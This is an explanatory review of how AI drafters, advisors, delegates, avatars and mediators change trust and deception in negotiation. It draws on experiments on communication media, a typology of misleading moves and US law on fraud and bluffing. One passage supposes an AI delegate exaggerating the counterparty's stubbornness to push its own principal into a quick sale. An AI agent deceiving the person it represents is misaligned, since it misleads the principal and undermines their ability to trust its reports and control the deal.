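# Trust and deception when people negotiate through AI

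## Negotiation, and the parts an AI can play in it

In a negotiation, people with partly opposed interests try to agree on terms that each of them prefers to having no agreement, whether over the price of a house, a pay rise or a child's bedtime. *Embracing Complexity* (Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer, 2023) dates the empirical study of negotiation to the 1960s. For most of the time since then, researchers could assume that a person had chosen the words around an offer. They no longer can, because large language models, AI systems that write text on request, now draft people's bargaining messages, advise them on what to ask for and sometimes negotiate in their place. Other software changes how a person looks and sounds on a video call. The experiments on how these tools affect honesty and trust between the people involved are recent, many of them from 2025 and 2026.

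### The vocabulary of bargaining

Maya is selling a used bicycle and Tom wants to buy it. A shop has offered Maya $40, so she will not take less from Tom. Tom has found a similar bicycle elsewhere for $70, so he will not pay Maya more. The shop's offer is Maya's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). Her reservation price, the worst price she would accept, is $40, and Tom's is $70. *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching note by Rowe, defines the reservation point as the point where the alternative becomes preferable to carrying on. A better alternative therefore moves that point, so if the shop raises its offer to $50, Maya's reservation price also rises to $50.

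The bargaining range runs from $40 to $70, so it is $30 wide. Any price inside it is better for both of them than no deal. At $55 they split the $30 evenly, with Maya doing $15 better than at the shop and Tom doing $15 better than with the other bicycle. At $65 Maya gets $25 of it and Tom gets $5. If Tom finds a bicycle for $35, the range turns negative, and they won't make a deal unless one of their limits changes.

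Negotiators typically know only their own reservation price, and sometimes only roughly, as Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting (2023) point out in *Beyond the First Offer*. Maya and Tom therefore have to estimate each other's limits from their offers and statements. If Tom knew that Maya's limit was $40, he would offer $41, so she has a reason to tell him that she could never go below $60.

Suppose Maya opens at $80. Tom answers with $45, she comes down to $70, he goes up to $54, and they settle at $60. Each move toward the other side's offer is a concession. The opening offer matters a lot because of anchoring, the tendency of a number heard early to pull later judgments toward it. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 90 studies with 16,334 participants and found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value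 of the final agreement. According to IMD's *The start of the deal*, a business school's plain-language account of the same analysis, the first mover comes out ahead in roughly 60% of negotiations. Ambitious first offers also caused more talks to collapse and left the people who received them less satisfied. All of these effects shrank as the number of issues under negotiation grew.

So far Maya and Tom have only been dividing $30, but they can also increase that amount. Maya has a child seat that fits the bicycle, and she was about to throw it away. Tom has a small daughter and would pay $15 for one. With the seat included, the deal is worth $45 to them together. At a price of $62, Maya gains $22 and Tom gains $23, so both do better than the $15 each would get from an even split without the seat. Negotiation scholars call the dividing part distributive and the increasing part integrative.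 The joint gain is the total a deal creates, however the parties divide it.

Finding the joint gain requires candor, which is risky. If Tom mentions his daughter and how long he has been looking for a bicycle with a seat, Maya may add the seat to the deal, or she may conclude that he is desperate and hold out for $80. Yang and Nyarko (2026) point out in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that both sides share the gains from disclosure, while the risk of exploitation falls on the person who discloses. So each keeps quiet, and they miss a deal that both would have preferred.

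### What "AI-mediated" means

The standard definition of AI-mediated communication comes from communication research. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) applies the term to exchanges between people in which a computational agent works for one of them, "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to help that person get what they want from the exchange. This excludes algorithms that decide which posts appear in a news feed, because they do not work on the messages themselves, and voice assistants such as Siri, because they do not represent another person.

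Hancock and colleagues sort these cases by how much the AI changes (from a corrected spelling to a whole new message), the medium, the AI's goal (such as sounding trustworthy or dominant), how much the AI does without supervision, and whether it serves the sender or the receiver. An app that tells Tom whether Maya sounds as if she is lying would serve Tom, the receiver.

"Mediated" is also used more loosely. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) tested Trucey, a chatbot that coaches workers before a difficult talk with their boss and plays the boss in rehearsal. This preparation can change what workers say, but they still talk to the boss directly. In an experiment with 267 people, Trucey reduced fear more than an ordinary chatbot did, though a static handbook left people feeling more empowered than either chatbot.

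### Five roles

In a negotiation, the person an AI works for is the principal and the person on the other side is the counterparty. An AI that stands between them is an AI intermediary. It can play five roles, which differ in who chooses the words, who can commit to a deal and what the counterparty sees.

| Role | Who chooses the words | Who can commit | What the counterparty sees |
|---|---|---|---|
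| Drafter | The AI, subject to the principal's edits | The principal | Messages under the principal's name |
| Advisor | The principal, who may follow the AI's suggestions | The principal | The principal's own messages |
| Delegate | The AI, within the principal's instructions | The AI | An AI agent, or what looks like the principal |
| Avatar | The principal | The principal | A generated or altered face or voice |
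| Mediator | The AI, in its own questions and proposals | Both principals, each by accepting | A third party that works for both sides |

**Drafter.** Maya types "tell him 60, but nicely" and the AI writes three warm sentences about how well the bicycle has served her, which she sends as her own. The message seems warm to Tom, but he can't tell whether the warmth is Maya's. Hancock and colleagues observed in 2020, when the common tools were autocomplete and Gmail's suggested replies, that senders usually didn't disclose the AI's part and that recipients presumably took the words as the sender's own.

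**Advisor.** Tom shows the AI his exchange with Maya. It recommends that he counter at $48 and ask what comes with the bicycle, and he writes the message himself. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) splits this role in two for an experiment in which 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. The "Advisor" proposed a move and the person decided, while the "Coach" waited for the person's own move and then criticized it. Both count as advisors in the sense used here, because the person decides what to offer. An advisor can easily become a drafter, though. Participants sent the Advisor's recommended offer unchanged 70.6% of the time. If Tom pastes in a suggested sentence word for word, the AI has drafted that message, whatever the product is called, so it is better to assign the role message by message.

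**Delegate.** Maya tells an agent to ask $75 for her bicycle and accept no less than $40. The agent negotiates with Tom, drops to $60, and accepts $52 without checking with her. In *Project Deal* (2026), run by the AI company Anthropic, agents traded employees' real belongings without asking the owners to approve the deals. An agent that haggles but needs Maya's approval for the final price falls between drafter and delegate, since the AI chooses the words while Maya keeps the power to commit. People seem to value that power. When Zhu and colleagues asked participants which mode they would choose for another game, 44% picked the Advisor and 19% the Delegate.

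**Avatar.** Now Tom and Maya are on a video call, and Tom's software makes him look friendlier and sound calmer. The words and the decision are still his, but Maya may be relying on his expression and voice to judge whether $50 is really all he can afford. Hancock and colleagues describe filters that alter a person's expression live, and editing tools that make a face look more trustworthy or more like the viewer's. If an AI also writes the words, the avatar role overlaps with the drafter's or the delegate's.

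**Mediator.** Maya and Tom have agreed on $55. An AI then interviews each of them privately. Maya mentions the seat, Tom mentions his daughter, and the AI proposes $62 with the seat, which replaces the old deal only if both accept. Yang and Nyarko tested this procedure on 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. When the AI offered a pair a revised deal, they accepted it 87% of the time. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the pairs' own agreements almost never contained. People are candid partly because the price is already fixed, so Maya cannot use Tom's eagerness to push it up, and either of them can veto the new proposal.

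An AI mediator speaks to both sides, who may not know that it is an AI. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) coaches each person privately before a negotiation. It is instructed to introduce itself as the person's mediator without mentioning AI, and to admit that it is an AI if the person asks.

The five roles go somewhat beyond Hancock and colleagues' definition. A mediator represents neither party, and an advisor that only says "hold at $60" has not written or changed a message. Both are still included because they change what one person comes to believe about another through the bargaining.

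### Two people, or a person and a company's bot

Suppose Tom gives up on Maya and goes to a resale company whose website haggles through a chatbot. The company has set a floor price, as Maya did for her delegate, and the exchange might read much the same. But it's possible that nobody at the company will ever read what Tom writes, and the bot's friendliness is no evidence of how a particular seller will treat him. Maya's delegate represents a person who owns the bicycle and will find out on Saturday whether Tom told the truth. Hancock and colleagues similarly count a bot that talks to voters for a political candidate as AI-mediated communication, but exclude assistants that represent no other individual.

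Much of the evidence on how two people bargain through AI comes from experiments in which a person negotiates with a bot. Experimenters like bots because a bot can play one side under the same instructions every time. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators, human mediators and no mediator, but the buyer in every dispute was a language model, and the human sellers learned this only at the end. Such designs can show how people respond to a given message, or how they treat an opponent they believe is a machine, but not whether two people trust each other afterwards, because only one of the negotiators is a person.

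### Three laboratory tools

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, yet many people turn small shares down, so the game measures how much money a person will give up to reject treatment they find unfair. Researchers can replace the human proposer with an AI and see whether the refusals change. The game leaves out most of the haggling, since there is no second offer and usually no talk, and both players know the size of the sum. Tom doesn't know it, so when Maya asks for $65 he cannot tell whether she is keeping most of a $30 range or barely beating the shop. A generous proposal is also hard to interpret, because the proposer may be trying to be fair or may fear refusal.

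In the trust game, a sender holds, say, $10 and may pass any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples whatever is sent, and the receiver returns as much or as little as she likes. If the sender passes on all $10, the receiver gets $30 and may return none of it. The amount sent measures trust, in the sense of accepting a risk because one expects the other party not to exploit it, and the amount returned measures whether the receiver deserved that trust. The sender's position resembles Maya's when she ships the bicycle before Tom has paid. However, generosity and a taste for gambling also increase the transfers. The receiver in the basic game makes no claim that could be false, so the game gives only indirect evidence about whether Tom believes Maya when she says that the frame has never cracked.

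A scored role play comes closest to a real sale. Participants get a role, several issues to settle and points for each outcome, then bargain in their own words. The researcher knows everyone's true priorities, so she can catch false statements about them and compare the deal with the best one available. Hale and Gratch used a dispute over a basketball jersey bought online, with 100 points per side spread over the refund, the two angry reviews and the apologies. Their AI buyer put 57 points on a refund, 16 on getting the seller's review removed, 14 on keeping its own review up and 13 on an apology. The average seller put 39 on refusing the refund, 30 on getting the buyer's review removed, 16 on keeping their own review up and 15 on an apology. Apologies aside, a full refund with both reviews removed gives the buyer 73 points and the seller 30, or 103 together. No refund with both reviews left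 up gives them 14 and 55, or 69 together. Hale and Gratch also measured how much room each dispute left for such trades, as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' points, so identical priorities give zero.

The precision depends on preferences that people have only just adopted. When Hale and Gratch's sellers restated their preferences after the dispute, the two rankings correlated at only 0.58 on average. The bonuses are also small, at most $3 in this case, and walking away earned nothing, whereas Maya can always go back to the shop. This adds to a concern of the Harvard negotiation scholar Max Bazerman, reported in the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, that people in studies may be more eager to reach agreement than negotiators outside them. If so, impasses, and perhaps the anger that causes them, would be rarer in the laboratory than in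 life. Most of these simulations also pair strangers who will never meet again, and Boothby and colleagues warn that a tactic that works on a stranger may fail on a friend.

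## How email, text, video and meeting in person change a negotiation

Researchers compared bargaining in person with bargaining by letter and telephone decades before AI could write offers. Their results matter here because most AI tools work through one of these older channels. When Maya's drafter writes to Tom, for example, he still receives text, which affects a negotiation whether a person or an AI wrote it.

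### What each medium carries

If Tom and Maya meet at her garage, he can see and hear her hesitate before she names a price. On the phone he can only hear it. In a live chat he may notice that she took a while to answer, but if she emails him the next morning, he won't notice any hesitation. Media differ in whether people can see and hear each other, and in synchrony, which is how quickly a reply can follow a message. They also differ in whether the sender can revise a message before sending it and whether the exchange leaves a record.

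| Medium | Sight | Sound | Time to a reply | Revision before sending | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Whole person | Yes | None | No | Only if someone takes notes |
| Video call | Mostly the face | Yes | Almost none | No | Only if someone records it |
| Telephone | No | Yes | Almost none | No | Only if someone records it |
| Live chat | No | No | Seconds | A little | Automatic |
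| Email | No | No | Minutes to days | As much as the sender likes | Automatic |

A medium that lacks one of these properties is not always worse. *Negotiation, Information Technology, and the Problem of the Faceless Other* (Nadler and Shestowsky) describes an experiment in which people playing car sellers had better technical information than their buyers. The sellers could "fast talk" buyers into a worse deal by instant message but not by email, where buyers had time to think and the results were more equal. Time to compose also helps people put several issues into one offer, such as $62 with the child seat and pickup on Saturday. *Schmooze or Lose* (Morris, Nadler and colleagues, 2002) found that email negotiators made more of these offers than people who met in person, though they did less of the small talk that builds rapport.

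Many of the classic experiments compared email with meeting in person. The two differ in every column of the table, so the results are hard to interpret. If pairs who negotiate by email do worse, the cause could be the missing faces, the missing voices or the delay.

### Why missing cues might hurt, and why they might help

*Communication Media and Negotiation* (Geiger, 2019) reviews at least half a dozen theories of communication that negotiation researchers have borrowed. The theories mostly come down to two opposed ideas about the main question, which is whether it hurts negotiators not to see or hear each other.

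The more familiar idea is that people need the cues. *The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior* (Walther, 2025), a review of 21 economics experiments, describes two versions of it. Media richness theory, from Daft and Lengel, ranks media by how many cues they transmit, such as gestures, expressions and tone of voice. Daft and Lengel recommended rich media for complicated problems, and negotiation is usually one. Social presence theory, from Short and colleagues, is about how far a medium lets people feel that someone else is there. Both theories imply that Maya and Tom will trust each other less and strike a worse deal by text than in person. In media richness theory, this is because Tom can't tell whether "that's really the best I can do" is a final offer or just frustration. In social presence theory, he understands her well enough, but she feels less real to him.

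In a 1970 experiment by Wichman, pairs played the prisoner's dilemma 78 times (described in Bazerman et al., 2000, a review of negotiation research). In that game each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Among players who could see and hear each other, 87% cooperated, compared with 72% of those who could only hear each other, 48% of those who could only see each other and 41% of those who could do neither. Hearing each other raised cooperation far more than seeing each other did. However, players who couldn't hear each other couldn't talk either, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of tone of voice from the effect of being able to make promises.

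Nadler and Shestowsky support the presence account with an experiment by Small and Loewenstein. Half of the participants got to keep $10, and each could give some of it to someone, chosen by a draw, who had lost theirs. People gave more when the draw came before their decision, so that the recipient was already a particular person, than when it came after, even though they never learned anything about the recipient. Tom may feel less of that sympathy for a counterpart he knows only as an email address.

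The opposing view is that seeing the other person adds pressure. In a 1977 experiment by Lewis and Fry (also described by Bazerman et al.), some pairs negotiated with a barrier between them. Among people with a selfish orientation, the barrier led to fewer pressure tactics, fewer impasses and higher joint profit. Researchers call this the barrier effect. The barrier made no significant difference to people who approached the negotiation as a shared problem. Lewis and Fry drew on an older finding that being watched is arousing. In their explanation, aroused people fall back on their strongest habits, which in a conflict are usually attack and retreat. Carnevale and colleagues found a similar effect among negotiators who were highly accountable for the result, and suggested that bargainers may read the other person's gaze as an attempt to dominate.

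Email offers the benefit of the barrier effect in hostile negotiations, but people tend to be ruder in text. Bazerman et al. cite a comparison by Dubrovsky and colleagues in which 24 four-person groups made 102 rude or impulsive remarks while making decisions by computer, and another 24 groups made 12 in person. Bazerman et al. therefore recommended the telephone for tense negotiations, because people can hear each other's voices without being stared at.

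Swaab and colleagues (2012), in *The Communication Orientation Model*, tried to reconcile the two ideas by proposing that the effect of seeing and hearing someone depends on whether the parties already want to cooperate. If Tom and Maya are strangers with no particular attitude to each other, seeing and hearing each other helps, because each learns enough about the other to risk some candor. If they are old friends, the extra cues make little difference, because they read each other's messages charitably in any medium. If they are former spouses dividing the furniture, they would do better without those cues, because each would take the other's expressions as provocation.

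### Six decades of mixed results

In 2005 Stuhlmacher and Citera published a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies, comparing face-to-face negotiation with negotiation by phone, video and text. Its main results, as reported by Lipp and Mohnen (2024) in *Communication media in electronic negotiations*, were that people who met earned higher profits and people who negotiated electronically were more hostile. This is roughly what we would expect from richness and presence, at least on average.

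Swaab and colleagues ran two meta-analyses, one on negotiation and one on group decisions, and sorted the studies by how cooperative the participants were to begin with. Being able to see or hear each other, or reply immediately, improved results for people with a neutral orientation, made no difference for cooperative people and hurt uncooperative ones. The researchers also predicted that these channels would help neutral negotiators less in East Asian cultures than in the West, because people there would be more inclined to cooperate from the outset. The studies supported this prediction. Kellogg School's *Email, video or face-to-face?*, an account from the university where three of the four researchers worked, adds their advice to restrict direct communication and bring in a mediator when the parties have a bitter history.

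This model is the best available explanation of why the older findings conflict, and it accounts well for Lewis and Fry's barrier finding. But Swaab and colleagues designed it to fit contradictory results and then tested it on results of the same kind, so its good fit is weaker evidence than correct predictions of new experiments would be. The East Asian comparison is a better test because the model could easily have failed it, but it also relied on existing studies.

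Orientation is also hard to determine in a real negotiation, because it can change in the first few minutes. Bazerman et al. describe unpublished work by Valley and Keros, who found that a very short opening exchange settled negotiators into a lasting script, either trusting or competitive. Pairs who never settled into the same script were much more likely to reach an impasse or a lopsided deal. If this is right, the medium may help create the orientation that then determines how much the medium matters. For example, a curt first email could start a competitive script.

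*From Letter to Twitter* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed six decades of findings on how the medium affects the negotiation process, profits and how people feel afterwards. Lipp and Mohnen report that the review covered 97 publications, and they quote Geiger's judgment that the field is "still far from consensus" on most effects. Some experiments found higher individual profits in person, while several others found no difference. One group found lower trust when people negotiated through electronic media, and another found no gap. In one of Geiger's own experiments, people were more satisfied negotiating by text than in person.

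Some of this disagreement comes from the tasks. Walther's review covers games in which each player can contribute to a common pot or keep the money and still benefit from the others' contributions. Groups that talked in person beforehand cooperated at least as much as groups that typed, and often more. The gap was no longer significant when players could punish those who had contributed nothing, and there was no gap in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where self-interest and the group's interest didn't conflict. The medium therefore seems to matter most when people can gain by cheating and get away with it. Many negotiation exercises offer little to gain from lying, so it isn't surprising if the medium changes little in them.

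### When one side knows more than the other

Valley, Moag and Bazerman (1998) studied a negotiation game called Acquiring a Company, in which lying is very profitable. The seller knows what the company is worth and the buyer does not. Both know that it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so there is always a price at which both would gain (Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues, 2015, *Experience and Gender Effects in an Acquiring-a-Company Experiment Allowing for Value Messages*).

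Suppose the company's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the seller values it at two thirds of that. If the buyer offers $60, the seller accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less to her, which means it is worth $90 or less to the buyer. The buyer then pays $60 for a company worth $45 on average. Lowering the offer doesn't help, because only sellers with even less valuable companies will accept it. In general, if the value runs from 0 to 1 and the seller values the company at a share *q* of it, the buyer's expected profit from an offer *p* (up to *q*) is (0.5 − *q*)*p*²/*q*². When *q* is above one half, every offer loses money on average. A cautious buyer therefore offers nothing, and both sides miss a deal that would have made them better off.

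Communicating helped when Valley, Moag and Bazerman let people negotiate freely, and it helped most in person. In theory it shouldn't have helped, since the owner of a bad company has as much reason to praise it as the owner of a good one. According to Bazerman et al., two of whom had worked on the experiment, pairs who met face to face achieved higher joint gains than pairs who used the telephone or wrote, because sellers told the truth more often. Buyers trusted the seller more whenever they could talk, whether in person or by phone, but sellers were more honest only in person.

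In the telephone pairs, buyers behaved as if they could rely on what they heard, while sellers felt free to mislead them. Bazerman et al. expect this to usually end in a bad deal for the buyer. In writing, suspicion and deceit were both more common, which makes an impasse more likely but puts the buyer on guard. A medium can thus raise trust without raising honesty, and this may be worse for the person who trusts than having no trust at all.

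Di Cagno and colleagues ran the same kind of game with almost no communication. The seller could send one number, the company's supposed value, and the buyer answered with one take-it-or-leave-it price. The 376 students played 30 rounds with changing partners. Sellers mostly overstated the value, although some told the truth throughout. Offers at or below the seller's own valuation, which sellers nearly always refused, rose from about 35% of all offers in the first ten rounds to 45% in the last ten. The experiment had no face-to-face group, so it can't separate distrust caused by the bare numbers from distrust caused by meeting a new stranger every round.

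Meeting also helps when both sides have a secret. In *How communication improves efficiency in bargaining games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), buyers and sellers talked before each submitted a price. Like Tom and Maya, each knew only their own valuation. The pairs completed more of the worthwhile deals than the maximum predicted by economic theory, especially after talking in person, because they used the conversation to agree on a single price that both would then submit.

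### Video against chat

Raveendhran, Kim and Ryu (2022), in *The Role of Digital Channels in Predicting Objective and Subjective Negotiation Outcomes*, tried to isolate the effect of sight and sound by keeping the timing the same. They ran two experiments, with 132 MBA students in April 2020 and 120 in November 2020, in which pairs negotiated a job offer by either Zoom video or Zoom chat. In the second experiment, they asked the chat users to write as if they were emailing. Each pair had to settle eight issues. The two negotiators wanted opposite things on salary and start date, and the same thing on job assignment and location, though neither knew they agreed. Each of the other four issues mattered more to one negotiator than to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions.

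Video did not bring more of those trades, though Raveendhran and colleagues had expected it to. On the four tradable issues, video users averaged 6,660 points and chat users 6,581 in the first experiment, and 6,425 against 6,270 in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a further analysis of both experiments together, the data were about 11 times more likely if the medium had no effect on these points than if it had one.

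But video and chat negotiations felt very different to the participants. In the first experiment, video users rated their enjoyment at 5.9 on a seven-point scale and chat users at 5.0. In the second, where chat users were imitating email, the ratings were 5.5 and 4.1. Video users also liked their partners more and felt better able to read their thoughts. Coders found an explicit sign of cooperation, such as an offer to compromise, in 87% of the video negotiations and 55% of the chats in the first experiment, and in 90% and 14% in the second. In the second experiment, 73% of pairs on video asked what the other side cared about, compared with 10% of pairs on chat.

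People asked much more about each other's priorities but ended up with no better a deal. Part of the reason may be that Raveendhran and colleagues had no points for pairs that reached no deal, and left them out of the comparison. According to a footnote, seven chat pairs and two video pairs reached no deal in the first experiment, as did ten chat pairs and two video pairs in the second. That makes 17 failures in chat and 4 on video, out of roughly 63 pairs in each medium, and a gap that large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. Counting each failure as zero points would cut the chat average in the second experiment from 5,490 to about 3,700, but the video average only from about 5,800 to 5,400.

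Scoring a failed negotiation as zero overstates the loss for anyone with a good alternative. Typing is also slower than talking, so some of the chat pairs may have run out of time. Even so, the finding that the medium affects feelings but not profits holds only for pairs who reached a deal, and chat seems to have made reaching one harder. Studies that drop failed negotiations tend to understate the disadvantage of text, and if some drop them and others don't, their results will differ for that reason alone.

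Lipp and Mohnen found a similar split among 187 people who negotiated by chat or video. Individual profits did not differ significantly, but chat users were less satisfied. They also found that the medium can favor some people over others, which an average across all negotiators would hide. On video, women used fewer words than men, which was associated with lower profits but a better experience of the negotiation. Gender had no significant effect in chat.

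### A medium drops cues, and an intermediary can make them

The effects described so far come from missing or delayed cues. A telephone hides Tom's face, and email also hides his voice and hesitation, whether or not they would hurt his bargaining position. An AI intermediary can hide only what would hurt it, such as the sentence that reveals how badly he wants the bicycle. It can also add a joke he didn't think of or a calm voice he doesn't have.

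Walther distinguishes cues, which people give off without meaning to, from signals, which they send on purpose to influence others. If Tom's voice shakes when he says he can't go above $50, the shake is a cue, and Maya learns something from it because he didn't choose it. Text removes the shake, while software that replaces it with a steady tone also adds a signal that looks to Maya like a cue.

Some cases fall on the border between a medium and an intermediary. The useful test is whether something selects a change for its effect on the other person. A phone line is a medium because it makes every voice a little thinner, whoever is speaking and whatever they want. Software that removes a barking dog from the background is still close to a medium, but software that removes a tremor because calm buyers get better prices is an intermediary. Human secretaries and agents have always been able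 to make such changes, so the distinction is older than AI, but few people making small private sales have had their help.

This gives a rough way to decide which of the older findings should still hold. If Maya uses a drafter, Tom still can't see or hear her. Raveendhran and colleagues found that people negotiating by chat liked each other less and had a poorer sense of each other's thoughts. I expect those effects to persist to the extent that they came from the missing face and voice. The orientation model should carry over too, but Swaab and colleagues were concerned with what the negotiators themselves wanted, and a drafter can write in a cooperative tone for someone who is out to win.

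The results on timing will probably hold only in part when negotiators use AI. Email protected the car buyers because it gave them time to think. A buyer with an AI advisor can get a considered answer within seconds, so they might be equally protected in a live chat. But an advisor could also help a seller fast-talk more fluently, and experimenters will have to test which effect is larger.

New evidence is most needed where older results depended on people writing their own words and showing their own faces. Only 14% of pairs in the email-like chats gave an explicit sign of cooperation, so Tom could learn something from seeing one. An AI drafter can put "I'm happy to compromise" into every message without any effort from Maya, and the phrase may then make Tom warmer, or he may stop noticing it. Walther reports that people expect more cooperation from attractive strangers and consider them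 more trustworthy. A negotiator who uses an avatar instead of ordinary video can show whichever face works best.

Valley, Moag and Bazerman's result is the hardest to extend to negotiation through AI. Their sellers may have been more honest in person because it is difficult to cheat someone you are looking at, or because they feared that the buyer would see the lie in their faces. The experiment couldn't separate these reasons, because both apply face to face and neither applies by telephone or in writing. An avatar can separate them, because Maya would still see Tom but her own face would no longer give her away. She should stay as honest as she would be in person if seeing the buyer is what keeps sellers honest, but probably not if they are honest because the buyer can see them.

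## What counts as deception when an AI carries the words

Whether an avatar would make Maya less honest depends on what counts as dishonesty. Suppose the frame of her bicycle cracked last spring and a welder repaired it. She can tell Tom that it never cracked, or she can talk only about the new tires, and either way he may ride home believing the frame was never damaged. Deception here means causing a false belief in another party, on purpose or by design, with or without a false statement. Negotiators forgive some kinds of deception, and courts punish others. An AI intermediary makes these kinds harder to tell apart, because the usual definitions assume a speaker who knows what she is saying.

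### Eight ways to mislead

All the examples come from the sale of the bicycle, for which Maya would accept $40 and Tom would pay $70.

| Move | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Stating what one believes to be false, so that the listener will believe it | Maya: "The frame has never cracked." |
| Misleading truth (palter) | Stating something true so that the listener infers something false | Maya: "A mechanic went over the frame in the spring." He was welding the crack. |
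| Omission | Leaving out a fact that would prevent or correct the listener's mistake | Maya: "It's blue, with 21 gears and new tires." |
| Bluff about a limit | Misstating one's reservation price | Tom: "I can't go above $50." |
| Puffery | Praising something in terms too vague to check | Maya: "You won't find a nicer bike in this town." |
| Invented rival offer | Claiming an offer that nobody made | Maya: "Someone offered me $65 this morning." |
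| False urgency | Making the listener believe in a deadline that doesn't exist | Maya: "I leave tomorrow, so I need an answer tonight." She isn't going anywhere. |
| Feigned emotion | Showing a feeling one doesn't have | Tom, sighing: "Sixty? Oh." He is delighted. |

A lie is defined here in the traditional way, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) divides into four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. A lie can therefore be true by accident. If Maya has confused this bicycle with another one and its frame never cracked, her denial is still a lie. A lie can also fail to deceive. If Tom spots the weld and doesn't believe her, Maya has lied to him but hasn't deceived him, because deceiving someone requires that they end up with a false belief.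 A palter isn't a lie, because the speaker believes what they say. Tom's sigh isn't a lie either, because it isn't a statement, but if he said "I'm heartbroken", that would be a statement about his feelings and could be a lie.

Philosophers disagree about when an omission is deception. According to the encyclopedia, Chisholm and Feehan count letting someone keep a false belief as deception. Others reply that keeping someone ignorant is different from causing a false belief. Whether Maya has deceived Tom could depend on what he believes. If he has never thought about cracks, she has left him ignorant. If he assumes that her list covers everything important, and she wrote it to make him think so, she has deceived him with true statements, which is called paltering.

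The eight moves overlap because some of the names describe how a person misleads and others describe what she misleads about. Maya can create false urgency with a lie, or with the true remark that she usually travels in the summer. What she misleads about seems to matter more in judging the moves. Jung argues in *Acceptable Lies in Contract Negotiations* (2021) that lawmakers should distinguish lies about price from lies about the product or about other offers. She reports that this distinction is supported by a survey she ran with Peter Krebs, which drew more than 3,000 responses from 13 countries.

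### Where American law draws the line

Fraud requires more than a false statement. A New York court listed its elements as the representation of a material existing fact, falsity, scienter (knowing that the statement is false), deception and injury (excerpted in New York Appellate Digest, 2019). Korobkin, Moffitt and Welsh (2004) add in *The Law of Bargaining* that the listener must have had good reason to rely on the statement. A seller who claims that a car gets eighty miles per gallon can be liable, but one who says that it gets good mileage probably can't, since no reasonable buyer relies on puffery.

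Courts treat a half-truth that implies a false fact like an outright false statement, according to Korobkin and colleagues, so Maya's remark about the mechanic may be no safer legally than her lie. The law on silence is less clear. Negotiators probably still have no general duty to volunteer information, but some courts make sellers disclose important facts that a buyer couldn't easily discover, such as an insect infestation in a house or, perhaps, a welded crack under fresh paint.

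Bluffing about a limit is the main exception. Korobkin and colleagues say it is universally recognized that a false statement about one's bottom line gives the other side no legal claim. In one of their examples, an insurance adjuster who said $900 was "all he could pay" would not have been liable even if he could have paid more.

American lawyers have a similar rule. Under Model Rule 4.1, the American Bar Association's template for state rules, a lawyer representing a client may not knowingly make a false statement of law or material fact to others. According to the official comment, negotiators by convention don't ordinarily take estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. The version in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* exempts such statements outright, while "ordinarily" in the national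 version leaves room for exceptions. Statements about costs are treated differently. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) describes a bar committee's example in which a negotiator makes a false statement of material fact by misstating a cost that is really only $20 per employee. Unlike a fraud victim, a bar association doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

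The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the exception in *United States v. Weimert* (2016). Weimert, a vice president at a struggling Wisconsin bank, was selling its share of a Texas property development. He led the buyer to think the bank wanted him to have a stake in the deal, and led the bank to think the buyer insisted on it. A jury convicted him of wire fraud, but the court reversed the conviction. It gave the example of a car whose seller would accept as little as $28,000 and whose buyer would pay as much as $32,000. Each lies about a "final offer" until they settle at $30,000. The court thought it absurd to say that each had defrauded the other of $2,000, because negotiators don't expect complete candor about each other's positions. But a seller who hid contaminated soil would be committing fraud, because the buyer would be mistaken about the land itself.

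The dissenting judge in *United States v. David Weimert* objected that Weimert had deceived his own company, which is different from bluffing the other side. The objection applies to AI delegates too. If Maya's delegate exaggerates Tom's stubbornness to get her to approve a quick sale, the custom of bluffing is a poor excuse, because she isn't bargaining with her own agent.

Tolerance for bluffing also depends partly on the country. According to Jung, German law forbids almost all lies in contract negotiations and lets the deceived party cancel the contract if the lie led to it. An agent that bargains by American custom in Germany could therefore get its principal into legal trouble.

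### Why people forgive a false limit but not a false rival

In 1946 the landlords of a commercial building in Boston told a tenant that a man named Levine had offered more than twice the current rent, and threatened eviction unless the tenant matched it. The tenant signed a new lease and later learned that no such offer existed. Massachusetts courts had treated such claims as mere sales talk for about a century, but in 1952 the state's highest court let the tenant sue. The law review comment *Torts—Lessor's Liability for Intentional Misrepresentation to Lessee* approved of the decision because a trial could establish whether the offer existed.

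An Oklahoma case combined a false rival offer with false urgency. Larry Beavers had offered $34,500 for a house and been turned down. According to Quimbee's *Beavers v. Lamplighters Realty*, an agent then told him that the builder was coming within the hour with a check for $37,000. Beavers panicked and paid $37,250. The builder later told him that he had never made an offer and had thought the house was worth only in the low $30,000s. Korobkin and colleagues cite this case and the Boston one as examples of courts allowing lawsuits over invented offers, but they call the law on such offers "less settled" than the law on limits. A negotiator can argue that claiming a rival offer is just another way of claiming a high limit.

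That argument is better than it first looks, because the obvious replies to it don't work. Tom can't check either Maya's rival offer or her limit. A limit can also sometimes be proved in court. The Seventh Circuit observed in *Weimert* that in large deals, internal emails would routinely show what each side was willing to accept.

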